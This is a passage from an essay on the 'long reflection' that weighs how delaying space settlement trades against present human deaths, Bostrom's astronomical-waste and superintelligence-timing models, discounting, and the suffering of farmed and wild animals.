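Ord's plan makes humanity safe first, but some risk would remain. If that risk were one in ten thousand per year, a 300-year reflection would carry a total risk of about 3 per cent, which would lower the threshold of 10 only to about 9. Over 10,000 years, the chance of survival would be 37 per cent, and people would need about an 86 per cent chance of learning the answer to justify waiting, even if the delay itself caused no loss. The claim that mistakes are worse than delay is therefore much more convincing for a reflection lasting centuries than for one lasting many millennia, unless humanity becomes far safer than that.

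The table assumes that launching the project avoids the danger. If the project carries dangers of its own, or if the same disaster would destroy it too, the risk counts less against waiting. People who expect settlement to protect humanity will find the table persuasive, while those who expect it to spread war and cruelty will think the table should count the danger against launching rather than waiting.

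### When the prospect of learning favours action

Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and concede that if people can learn only by acting, the prospect of learning strengthens the argument for some development. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the coast of California to find out whether there is any oil. Fisher and Hanemann consider such cases unusual in conservation, where researchers can study a plant's medicinal properties without bulldozing its habitat.

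Moral views disagree about whether ethics is like botany, where research can proceed without development, or like oil drilling, where people learn what is there by drilling. A philosopher who trusts thought experiments can do research without settling another planet. People who share Stocker's doubts about solving ethics "in a vacuum" would want some practical trials, and could propose a single small settlement, run on unfamiliar principles, as an experiment.

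How much this would help depends on whether the experiment stays small. Fisher and Krutilla point out that nobody can divide the atmosphere into plots and test pollution on one of them. They also warn about slow results. Refrigerators release most of their ozone-destroying gases only after people scrap them, and the resulting skin cancers take even longer to appear, so by the time anyone learns the outcome, it is too late to prevent much of the harm. A settlement that could send out its own settlers would have the same problem. One that couldn't reproduce or leave would be a better test, though its inhabitants might resent being used as an experiment.

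The economist Larry Epstein found a different exception in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). He confirmed that the prospect of better information discourages irreversible commitment in an all-or-nothing choice, but found that it sometimes has the opposite effect when people can choose how far to commit. It still discourages a planner from paving over farmland for roads, but its effect on a saver dividing a fixed sum between three periods depends on the saver's preferences. Money spent is gone for good, so a saver who will soon learn more about future returns has a reason to hold more back. But the information will also help the saver manage whatever is left, which makes it less necessary to go without now. Savers who happily accept a lean period in exchange for a rich one save more when they expect to learn, while those who want a steady standard of living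 spend more.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that this exception is rather special. It arises when benefits in one period can't easily make up for their absence in another, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up benefits over time. Their reply seems right for dams and highways, but the special case is quite common in moral philosophy. Many people deny that great happiness in the distant future can compensate for agony today, and they resemble the saver who wants every period to go tolerably well. If reflection will make later generations much wiser and better able to use what they inherit, such people have a reason to spend more on those who are suffering now. That spending is also irreversible, since nobody can recover the money and labour.

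Epstein's exception applies to how humanity divides its resources while it waits, not to the choice between launching the probes and holding them back. On some moral views, a plan that treated every large expenditure as premature would divide those resources wrongly.

Narain and colleagues also show that keeping options open needn't mean doing less. They reconsider Epstein's example of a firm that must order machinery before it knows its product's price but can hire workers afterwards. A firm with few machines can produce the widest range of output if workers can easily replace machines, but otherwise a firm with many machines is more flexible. By the same reasoning, a society that stopped building things in order to reflect might end up with fewer possible futures than one that kept developing its abilities but didn't use them in irreversible ways. People who want growth to continue during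 the pause could therefore defend growth as a way of keeping options open.

### The precautionary principle and losses on both sides

The precautionary principle is a looser version of the economists' advice. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that may be serious or irreversible. This is a rule against delaying protective action, so it supports a long reflection less than it might seem to. For climate change, Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", and the worry about irreversible harm usually favours the second. Richard Posner, an American judge, makes the same argument in economic terms, describing early cuts in emissions as buying an option to stop warming more cheaply later.

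Both sides of the argument about a pause could therefore claim to be taking precautions. Someone worried about self-copying probes would ban them before anyone is sure they would do harm, and someone worried about severe suffering on Earth would act against it before philosophers agree on how much it matters.

Sunstein's general objection is that there are often irreversible losses on both sides. Cutting back on fossil fuels may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has permanent dangers of its own, and money spent on new equipment is hard to recover. American courts have faced this problem when asked to temporarily halt projects that might damage the environment. Some began with a presumption in favour of halting, but made an exception where a halt would itself do irreparable damage. For instance, if loggers needed a road to remove diseased trees, closing it could let the infection spread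 through the national forests. The Supreme Court later rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on each side.

A long reflection resembles such an order, and its critics can point to suffering and deaths during the pause as its equivalent of the diseased trees. These harms are as permanent as the settlement of a galaxy. But irreversibility alone doesn't justify special precautions, because, as Sunstein notes, time runs in one direction and every loss is irreversible. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon, Jones permanently loses the chance to spend that afternoon working. The loss must also be serious, and an agonising life is serious on almost any moral view.

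In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that taking precautions against everything would mean forbidding every step, "including no step at all." Defenders of precaution think he exaggerates. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* accepts that offshore drilling and nuclear power may both carry risks, but denies that the options in every choice are equally risky.

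A defender of the long reflection can make a similar point. Both a pause and a premature settlement may cause irreversible harm, but society can end a pause if the harm proves too great, whereas it couldn't recall the probes. The loss from the pause would grow each year, while the loss from a mistaken settlement might continue for billions of years after everyone had recognised the mistake. This is the real asymmetry in Arrow and Fisher's model, and it remains even when people suffer during the pause. It is a reason to keep the later choice open, but it doesn't compensate those people, and it assumes that society could end the pause, which Hanson doubts.

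Sunstein adds that the cost of keeping options open "might be paid mostly by those who can least afford it." A global limit on emissions, for example, could hold back poor countries. The economist Thomas Schelling thought it made no sense for the present generation to pay for the problems of later generations, which would probably be richer. The first generations of a long reflection could make the same objection.

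Flexibility isn't always desirable either. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he didn't trust the choice he would make when he heard the Sirens, and Sunstein suggests that societies may sometimes value binding themselves in this way as much as keeping an option open. A person who is sure that torture is wrong would rather have an unbreakable ban today than leave the question open for ten thousand years. In the economists' model, that person has a credence of 1 and nothing left to learn.

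## Bostrom's calculation of what delay costs

The economists' model shows how much delay is worth accepting, but someone still has to estimate how much a delay would lose. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated this loss for the total view. The loss was enormous, yet he concluded that people who hold the total view should care far more about safety than about speed. In a 2026 working paper, he asked what people already alive should want and concluded that they should be much less willing to wait.

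### The lives forgone each second

Bostrom notes that stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, a planet-sized computer around each star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. On these estimates, the computers could simulate 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives.

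A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. Anyone who doubts that a computer could be conscious can use a second estimate, based on ten billion biological humans around each star. That gives 10²³ people alive at any one time and about 32 trillion lives lost each second.

A one-second delay moves the whole schedule of settlement back by a second. The delay doesn't change when the stars burn out, so civilisation has one second less at full size. The 32 trillion births are lost from that period at full size, rather than at the time of the delay.

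Many people who aren't utilitarians would also count this as a loss. Bostrom's argument works for someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty, provided they don't count a life for less because many others exist or because it comes later. It also assumes that the future lives would be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that even present lives usually are. A suffering-focused critic would look at the exceptions. If one life in a million were dreadful, the biological estimate would include 32 million dreadful lives for each second of settlement, and to this critic delay would start to look like a benefit.

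### Why the total view can wait

Bostrom concludes that making settlement more likely matters more than making it happen sooner, although these numbers seem to be a reason for haste. His argument rests on the fact that galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled civilisation lasted one billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of its value. Raising the chance that settlement ever happens by one percentage point would make up for that loss, which is why Bostrom can say such a gain is worth a delay of over ten million years.

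Ten thousand years is one 100,000th of a billion years. Reflecting for that long would still forgo 10²⁵ biological lives, more than a quadrillion times the present population. But on the total view, it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good future by more than a thousandth of a percentage point.

The share is smaller still if civilisation lasts longer. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use estimates of ten billion years for a civilisation confined to the solar system and ten trillion for one that fills the Milky Way. Ten thousand years is a millionth of the first and a billionth of the second. The share would reach 1 per cent if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted only about a million years, like a typical mammal species.

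Waiting also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), something that left today at the speed of light could reach places that are now up to about 16.6 billion light years away. A 10,000-year wait shortens that distance by 10,000 light years. This reduces the reachable volume by a little under two millionths, or about 1,800 of every billion galaxies now within reach. A million-year wait would put about 180,000 of every billion out of reach.

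In an interview that MichaelA excerpts, the interviewer asked MacAskill whether astronomical waste should affect how long the reflection lasts. He said it already informed his view, and that even a million years was very little time.

On the total view, danger during the pause matters much more than the pause's length. Each year of delay loses a billionth of a billion-year future, whereas a one-in-ten-thousand annual risk of extinction loses 100,000 times as much in expectation. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste*, people who use that phrase often mean the loss from never expanding, or from expanding badly, rather than the loss from expanding late. Someone who objects to the long reflection because of astronomical waste could therefore be worried about either delay or failure, and only the worry about failure matters much on the total view.

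Bostrom was comparing delay with existential risk, not writing about moral reflection. He defined existential risk as the risk of an outcome that destroys intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limits its potential. Filling the galaxies with the wrong things might count as such an outcome, so reflection that prevented it would be worth a great deal. But total utilitarians who are already sure what the right things are would, by their own figures, be giving up 10²⁵ lives if they waited for other people to reach the same view.

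### What people alive now would lose

About 63 million of the world's 8.2 billion people died in 2025, according to Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) in *How many people die and how many are born each year?* That is roughly 173,000 a day, or two every second. On a person-affecting view, if going faster would have saved those two people, their deaths matter far more than the 32 trillion people who might have lived.

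At the present rate, 630 billion people would die during a 10,000-year reflection, nearly all of them born after it began. The deaths of those born after it began probably don't count against the pause on a person-affecting view. Bostrom points out that any large change in policy alters who is conceived, for example by changing which sperm fertilises which egg. Someone born 5,000 years into the reflection would almost certainly not have existed without it, so it can't have made that person worse off unless their life is not worth living.

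That leaves the 8.2 billion people alive at the start. Unless medicine advances, almost all of them will die within about 110 years, so on this view nearly the whole loss comes in the first century. A 200-year reflection is about as bad for them as a 10,000-year one, so defenders who offer to shorten the plan from millennia to centuries would barely help them.

The loss also depends on whether anyone now alive could have lived to enjoy a settled universe. If no one could, postponing settlement takes nothing from them. Bostrom reasoned in 2003 that extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each existing person, which is terrible but comparable with the toll of poverty and disease. But given how poor technological forecasts have been, he thought it overconfident to put the chance that some of them would survive that long below 1 per cent. If they would gain billions of years of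 wonderful life, even a 1 per cent chance could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

The prize is only that large if extra resources keep making a life better. Bostrom noted that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money, but suggested that future technology might find better uses for wealth, such as expanding people's minds. If so, someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives. On the total view, only the risk of catastrophe matters much, so Bostrom argued that its supporters should always choose safety over speed.

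### Bostrom's 2026 model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a quantitative model to study when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might cure ageing or might kill everyone. This decision differs from when to settle space, but its structure is similar, and Bostrom works out in detail what existing people would lose through delay. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but would also be in danger without it.

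In the simplest version, people alive now have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once is better than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

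A second version lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. If the launch happens after t years, an existing person can expect to live for

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

years. Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The initial risk of catastrophe is p₀, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive for the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

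If the risk that launching would kill everyone starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19 per cent. Another year of research would cut it by nearly two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die in that year, so an average person's chance of reaching the new era would hardly change.

Many people will find that result monstrous, and it follows from how the model counts. Bostrom notes that x could equally stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies, so a launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would pass the first test. Most people would call that mass murder, even though it raises average life expectancy. They may also want the world to go on after them, which a count of their own years leaves out.

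Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. Bostrom can partly account for this caution by assuming that each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. The best delays then become somewhat longer, but they are still usually years rather than centuries. He advises moving quickly towards the technology and then pausing briefly, once researchers can test the real system, before using it fully.

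The statistician Olle Häggström considers the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, one of the existing people whose interests the model covers, and thinks the race towards superintelligence affects his chances of living to 65. Bostrom says that the analysis leaves out the impersonal perspective and doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

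In the model, existing people who are old, sick or miserable should want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore usually favours speed. An exception is the view that about 70 years is a full life, which would favour a longer wait because only the young would still have something essential to lose. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age looks unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness.

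He also describes how a pause could go on indefinitely without anyone wanting that. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each group has reason to wait another few decades. By then, a new group with the same reason has replaced them. Hanson feared that people would come to love the pause, but on this account it could continue even if they didn't.

### Discounting the future

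Some people think that benefits count for less the later they come, even when nothing else differs. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the loss from delay would still be enormous with moderate discounting. But discounting shortens the delay that a gain in safety can justify. Suppose that settlement is almost certain to happen eventually. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a four-month delay reduces its value by 1 per cent, so a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of success justifies waiting only four months, compared with ten million years without discounting. Even at 0.1 per cent a year, the same gain justifies waiting only ten years, and a 10,000-year reflection would leave settlement worth about 1/22,000 of its original value.

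Most people who discount the future won't care much about settling galaxies, because it would take so long, so the long reflection is not as bad by their standards as this makes it sound. They are more likely to object to any losses the pause causes over the next few decades.

Discounting can also be a reason to wait. The table shows the best delay when the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 per cent, using figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

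| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life afterwards twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch at once | 142 years | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29 years | Launch at once |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

A failed launch kills people who would otherwise have had about 40 more years. Discounting the future reduces the value of those years much less than the value of the centuries that a success would add, so launching looks worse and waiting looks better. But if success would also make life much better straight away, people who discount the future don't want to postpone the improvement, and the best delay gets shorter again. So knowing that someone discounts the future is not enough to predict whether they will favour a pause.

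### Value that has to come first

In *Metaethical Fanaticism (Dialogue)*, Gloor (2020) imagines a man who asks a superintelligent adviser to do whatever is objectively good. In the comments, Gloor and MichaelA discussed whether people who doubt that objective morality exists should still want a long reflection. Gloor thought there were strong arguments for reflection, but added that on some moral views, the best opportunity to do good may come before the reflection begins.

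MichaelA agreed the next day that this was a reason to temper the focus on the far future, and that astronomical waste was another. MichaelA still leaned towards that focus, but might end the reflection after a few centuries even if a few more millennia would make people slightly surer what to do. MichaelA conceded that concern for the long term alone would favour the extra millennia. Bostrom's arithmetic supports this, since three more millennia would lose only three millionths of a billion-year future. The shorter limit makes sense only as a compromise with views that put more weight on the present.

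Gloor gave no examples, but one would be a missionary who believes that people must hear the gospel before they die. Every year, 63 million people die. Another would be someone who thinks that a government owes compensation to the living victims of its crimes, because it can't compensate them after they die. Neither would have to stop work during a pause on permanent choices, but they would lose if the reflection took money and attention away from their causes, or if everyone else came to treat urgent moral claims as questions for later.

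### A pause that leaves medicine and growth alone

Defenders can similarly point out that a ban on interstellar probes needn't stop anyone from curing cancer. MacAskill also assumed that, before the reflection began, humanity would have far more technological power than it has today. If that included a cure for ageing, the person-affecting objection would be much weaker.

In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. A 50-year wait would then expose them to five years of ordinary risk and 45 years at a tenth of it, equivalent to less than ten years at today's rates. If medicine achieved the full 1,400-year life expectancy, about 81 per cent of the people alive at the start of a 300-year reflection would survive to the end, but fewer than one in a thousand would survive a 10,000-year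 reflection. So once ageing is curable, shortening the reflection from millennia to centuries becomes a real concession to people with a person-affecting view.

Economic growth during the pause achieves much less on the total view. In the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use, Earth can support 10¹⁰ biological lives a century, the solar system 10¹⁹ and the Milky Way 10²⁵. A society that filled the solar system while it reflected would have a billion times as many people as Earth can support, but only a millionth as many as it could have had by settling the galaxy. Nearly all the value forgone on the total view lies in other star systems, which the pause puts off limits.

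But medicine may be hard to separate from permanent choices. A person can stop taking a drug against ageing, but a society in which powerful people no longer die could find it very hard to change its rulers or their values. Some treatments for ageing might also be among the genetic improvements that Ord wanted to postpone, and people now alive would then die because of that caution.

The cure might also depend on superintelligence, as it does in Bostrom's main model. In that case nobody could get the cure before taking the irreversible gamble. Bostrom accepts that specialised AI or ordinary medical research might defeat ageing without superintelligence, but he gives no probability for this. Two people who agree that only existing people matter could therefore disagree completely about the long reflection if one expects the cure to arrive without superintelligence and the other doesn't.

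## Farmed and wild animals during a long pause

A cure for ageing might let people live through a long reflection, but it wouldn't help farmed animals, because people kill them long before they grow old. Bostrom's estimates of the losses from delay left animals out. People with a suffering-focused view usually count animals, and they tend to think that relieving severe suffering is urgent. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, point out that when people call something an emergency, they generally mean suffering or another serious harm, not a missed chance of pleasure. Someone who sees industrial farming as an emergency may therefore think 10,000 years is too long to spend on reflection.

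### How many animals

People killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses United Nations data. Fish farms killed an estimated 86 to 181 billion fish in 2022, with a central estimate of about 133 billion, according to Fishcount, a fish welfare website. Using that central estimate, the total is about 221 billion farmed animals a year, or about 3,500 for every human death.

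The table shows what these rates, and two others, would add up to if they stayed constant. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.

| Animals | Deaths a year | Over 100 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 88 billion | 8.8 trillion | 880 trillion |
| Farmed fish | 133 billion | 13 trillion | 1.3 quadrillion |
| Farmed land animals and fish together | 221 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 quadrillion |
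| Farmed crustaceans | 630 billion | 63 trillion | 6.3 quadrillion |
| Wild fish caught | 1.1–2.2 trillion | 110–220 trillion | 11–22 quadrillion |

The figure for crustaceans, such as shrimp, also comes from Fishcount, which gives a range of 310 to 950 billion. The wild catch figure is an annual average for 2000 to 2019 from Mood and Brooke's *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (2024). They add that fishing crews don't stun most of these fish before killing them. The totals are probably too low. Mood and Brooke had no data on illegal fishing or on fish thrown back dead, and Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* explains that the figures for land animals leave out those that die of disease or accidents before slaughter.

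Nobody knows what people will eat in a hundred years, let alone ten thousand. Faunalytics found that the slaughter of land animals grew by 1.85 per cent in 2024, about twice as fast as the human population. If that growth continued for a century, 25 trillion land animals would be killed, compared with 8.8 trillion if slaughter stayed at its 2024 level. The number of farmed fish killed has grown faster still, rising ninefold between 1990 and 2019, according to Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*. But a cheap and convincing substitute for meat could end animal farming within decades.

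Deaths are also a poor measure of how long animals suffer, because many American chickens raised for meat live only five to seven weeks. An alternative is to count the animals alive at any moment. Reducing Suffering's *How Many Wild Animals Are There*, a page by Brian Tomasik, gives 24 billion farmed land animals in 2007. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* gives 73 to 180 billion living farmed fish, based on data for 2015. That makes 100 to 200 billion in all, so each century of reflection would contain 10 to 20 trillion years of farmed animals' lives. This total doesn't measure how many of those years amount to severe suffering, which would differ between a hen in a crowded cage and a cow in a field.

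Wild animals are far more numerous than farmed ones and much harder to count. For birds, which are better studied than most animals, *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* gives a median of about 50 billion and a mean of 428 billion. Tomasik, who calls his figures amateur estimates, puts wild land vertebrates at between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ and marine vertebrates at 10¹³ or more. Even if there were only 10¹³ wild vertebrates, they would outnumber farmed ones by 50 or 100 to one.

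Insects, mites and their relatives far outnumber all of these. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the soil alone contains about 10¹⁹ of them, nearly all mites and springtails. It is unclear whether mites can suffer, but if each soil arthropod had a millionth of the moral weight of a fish, together they would count as much as about ten trillion fish.

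The number of young that die is one reason to suspect that much of life in the wild goes badly. A female dust mite lays 60 to 100 eggs, and if the population is stable, only two of those offspring on average survive to reproduce. Many fish and insects lay far more. If those early deaths are painful and the short lives before them contain little pleasure, then most animals ever born have had bad lives, though both conditions are open to dispute.

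### Whether the pause would prolong the suffering

Of the 2.2 quadrillion deaths, the long reflection would cause only those that happen because it prolongs farming. Farming already exists, and it might continue for just as long if humanity settled other planets without reflecting. If the reflection delayed the end of farming by ten years, it would cause 2.2 trillion extra deaths.

A long pause could delay the end of animal farming by diverting money and attention from animal welfare, as it might from other urgent causes. But it could also end farming sooner. If people became as empathetic and well informed as MacAskill hopes, they might close the farms within the first century. The total would then be at most 22 trillion animals, about 1 per cent of the total for 10,000 years of farming.

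A much shorter reflection would also greatly reduce the total. *For A Deep Reflection* proposes reflecting with the help of AI, which might achieve more in a few years than unaided humans could in a thousand. If this took five years, about 1.1 trillion farmed animals would still die in the meantime, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive.

Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, rejects the kind of excuse a defender might offer by saying that letting farms continue is not as bad as setting them up. Vinding asks readers to imagine being offered a hundred dollars on condition that somebody is tortured for an hour. Few people would think it defensible to accept. Vinding then asks them to suppose that an hour of torture is about to happen anyway and that a hundred dollars would prevent it. Keeping the money seems less terrible, but the outcome is practically the same,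 with one person a hundred dollars richer and another in agony. If Vinding is right, the fact that the farms existed before the pause does not excuse humanity for letting them continue. But this argument applies only if the farms would have closed without the pause. Otherwise, the pause has not made the animals worse off.

### Adding up suffering over all time

A negative utilitarian who counts suffering equally whenever it occurs might support the pause even if it kept the farms open for 10,000 years. Vinding imagines a future population of 10³² people, of whom 99.999999 per cent are extremely happy and the other 10²⁴ have lives full of extreme suffering. The number of people suffering would be about 450 million times the number of farmed animals that would die during the pause.

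If the reflection reduced the chance of a future like the one in Vinding's example by more than one in 450 million, it would prevent more suffering in expectation than it allowed, even if each farmed animal's suffering were as bad as a whole human life of agony, which few people believe. Including wild animals changes the result more. Soil arthropods would live a total of 10²³ years during 10,000 years of reflection, compared with 10²⁶ years of human agony in Vinding's example if each of those human lives lasted a century. If a year of arthropod life counted as much as a year of human agony, the reflection would have to reduce the chance of the bad future by one in a thousand, which is still a modest requirement for 10,000 years of thought.

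By the same arithmetic, the pause would be a mistake if it made the bad future slightly more likely. So people who add up suffering over all time will care mainly about how the reflection affects what comes afterwards, including any suffering that space settlement might bring. They would still want to close the farms during the pause, since 2.2 quadrillion deaths are terrible by any ordinary standard, but they wouldn't give up the pause to do it.

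Reducing Suffering, in an essay comparing short-term with far-future work, observes that most people who want to reduce suffering concentrate on helping people and animals now. Some may not have thought about the far future, while others may have thought about it and have doubts. One consideration the essay lists is that short-term work is less likely to backfire. Closing a cruel farm has a fairly predictable result, but nobody knows how a period of reflection would affect galaxies a million years from now.

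If those effects are pure guesswork, the huge numbers no longer support waiting. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding argues that compassion and other virtues would give people good reason to reduce suffering even if they had no idea which actions improve the long-term future, though he doubts that they know so little. Someone in that position would see no reliable benefit from waiting to weigh against the animals' suffering, and might reasonably put the animals first.

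### When later happiness can't compensate

Other suffering-focused views never allow people to trade agony for happiness. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding argues that preventing extreme suffering should take priority over everything else. He means suffering so intense that the victims can't consent to it however hard they try, and judge, even if only for a moment, that nothing good could make up for it. On this view, people should minimise the number of such moments.

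Vinding's example is Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in a gas explosion in 1973. Doctors treated him for ten months against his will, and the treatment was about as agonising as the fire. Cowart later earned a law degree, married and led what he considered a happy life, but he still wished they had let him die. Vinding refuses to tell Cowart that he was wrong. If decades of his own happiness can't compensate Cowart for his suffering, it is hard to see how the happiness of a future civilisation could compensate a pig for what it suffered.

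A pig can't judge that its suffering outweighs every possible good, but Vinding's principle gives that suffering the same priority if it is as intense as suffering that humans find impossible to outweigh. This would not cover every farmed animal, but Vinding's book mentions a million animals boiled to death each year in American slaughterhouses. Over 10,000 years, that would be ten billion deaths, far fewer than 2.2 quadrillion but each serious enough to count. In the wild, lions and baboons sometimes eat their prey alive, and the victim may stay conscious for a long time.

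On the total view, a slightly better chance of a good future can justify a very long delay. But on Vinding's principle, the happiness of that future would not justify even one additional animal being boiled alive, so the argument that a long reflection could lead to a more wonderful future does not justify the delay.

Vinding's principle covers future victims of extreme suffering as well as present ones, so it can support a long pause meant to prevent such suffering later. If reflection would spare 10²⁴ people lives of torment, and humanity had to choose between that and ending the boiling of chickens today, the principle would favour reflection. It rules out trading animals' agony for future happiness, but it doesn't give present victims priority over future ones.

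The animals alive now would be decisive only given a further principle, such as a duty to rescue. Vinding describes walking past a house in which someone is being tortured and being able to stop it at no risk. Walking on to pursue some other aim would seem as wrong as anything could be. He uses the example to argue that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs, but it may instead suggest that people owe something special to a victim they can help right now, and that they can't meet this obligation by promising to help a larger number later. Few of us would excuse the passer-by for walking on because he was working to prevent torture in the next millennium.

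A duty to help present victims would be very hard to defend if it never gave way to larger emergencies. A doctor who drives past a car crash because a hospital is on fire may be doing the right thing. But if the duty can give way, the argument again depends on how much future suffering the reflection would prevent. The duty is most convincing when the later benefit is uncertain and remote, as the benefits of the long reflection are.

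The Swedish philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson proposed a strict rule that he thought should always come first. As Knutsson and Vinding summarise it, nobody may benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if someone else would die, suffer unbearably or be degraded as a result. The rule would forbid prolonging cruel farming so that comfortable people could have a better future, but it doesn't clearly settle whether prolonging it is allowed if the reflection would save others from unbearable lives.

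The psychologist Richard Ryder holds that we should concern ourselves mainly with whoever suffers most, rather than add up the suffering of all the victims. On this view, the 2.2 quadrillion deaths would be no worse than the worst single case among them, and extending the pause from a century to 10,000 years would matter only if someone in the extra time suffered more than anyone in the first century. So a person who cares about almost nothing but suffering could still be fairly indifferent to the length of the pause.

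### Fixing the worst problems first

In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill replies that humanity might already have fixed "poverty and so on" before the pause. If it had also ended animal farming, no farmed animals would be left to suffer, and a large part of the objection would disappear. But he named only poverty, and it isn't obvious that animal farming would be among the problems already fixed.

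Almost everybody wants to end poverty, though Catholics, libertarians and utilitarians may disagree about how to do it. But most people eat meat, and many believe that animals are there for humans to use. In the same interview, MacAskill estimated that the philosopher Peter Singer's arguments about animals and distant strangers had changed the beliefs and behaviour of probably tens of thousands of people. He rightly took this as evidence that philosophy can be influential, but it also means the arguments have persuaded only a tiny fraction of the world's 8.2 billion people.

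Some defenders of reflection already think factory farming is wrong. Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from *The Precipice*, describes the treatment of billions of animals in the meat industry and the natural world as an injustice that must end. *For A Deep Reflection* lists factory farming and wild animal suffering among the mistakes that people might spread to other planets if they left today. Neither text makes ending them a condition for starting the reflection, though Ord's plan does require humanity to be safe from catastrophe first.

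A defender of the pause could require animal farming to stop while people reflect, but then the reflection would no longer leave the moral status of animals open. Cattle farmers would have to give up their work before the debate about whether it was wrong. If the farms stay open, people who think that farming is an atrocity have to watch it continue while everyone else decides. Either arrangement favours one side, and leaving the farms open favours the side whose view already prevails.

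MacAskill's arguments about moral uncertainty may help here, because people don't have to be certain that a hen's suffering matters to stop causing it. If there is even a one-in-ten chance that killing 88 billion animals a year is a moral catastrophe, giving up the cruellest kinds of farming seems a modest precaution. This is a strong argument for people with doubts, but it won't persuade someone who is sure that animals don't matter morally. That person could fairly object that the plan was supposed to rely on things that look good on almost any moral view.

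If people learned to make better meat without animals before the reflection began, animal farming might end without any moral agreement. Technology's record so far is not encouraging, since it made industrial farming possible and the number of farmed animals has kept rising. Still, such meat is probably the best hope of satisfying both sides.

Suffering in the wild would be much harder to fix in advance. Ord mentions the natural world, but he writes of harms industry has inflicted on animals and their environment, so he may have been thinking more of pollution and lost habitats than of hunger, parasites and predators. Conservationists generally want more wild animals, but Tomasik notes that people who are pessimistic about how those animals live may prefer fewer, so they might regard the return of a forest as a misfortune. Until people settle this disagreement, they can't agree on what would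 count as a fix. Redesigning an ecosystem might also be one of the permanent choices that a pause forbids. MacAskill's reply therefore leaves out the great majority of animals that may be suffering.

### The length of the pause

None of these animals has any say in how long the reflection lasts. MacAskill makes a similar point about people in the Future of Life Institute interview, where he says that a few hundred years ago, asking what society wanted would have meant asking what white men wanted. People who vote for another century of debate would live through part of it and could change their minds if it went badly, but more than 800 generations of chickens, each living six weeks, would pass through the farms in that time.

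Advocates could speak for the animals, but if the farms stayed open until the parties reached an agreement, even very good advocates would be in a weak bargaining position, because delay would harm the animals. The advocates might have to accept a worse settlement for the rest of the universe in return for closing the farms sooner.

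## The argument for surviving so that later generations can decide

Many people with suffering-focused views worry about what happens to animals on Earth, but they worry more about what people might do in space. Defenders of reflection reply that if humanity survives and thinks carefully, wiser descendants can still decide not to settle space, whereas extinction would permanently rule out every option. On this argument, even someone who suspects that settling space would be terrible should put survival first and leave the decision to later generations.

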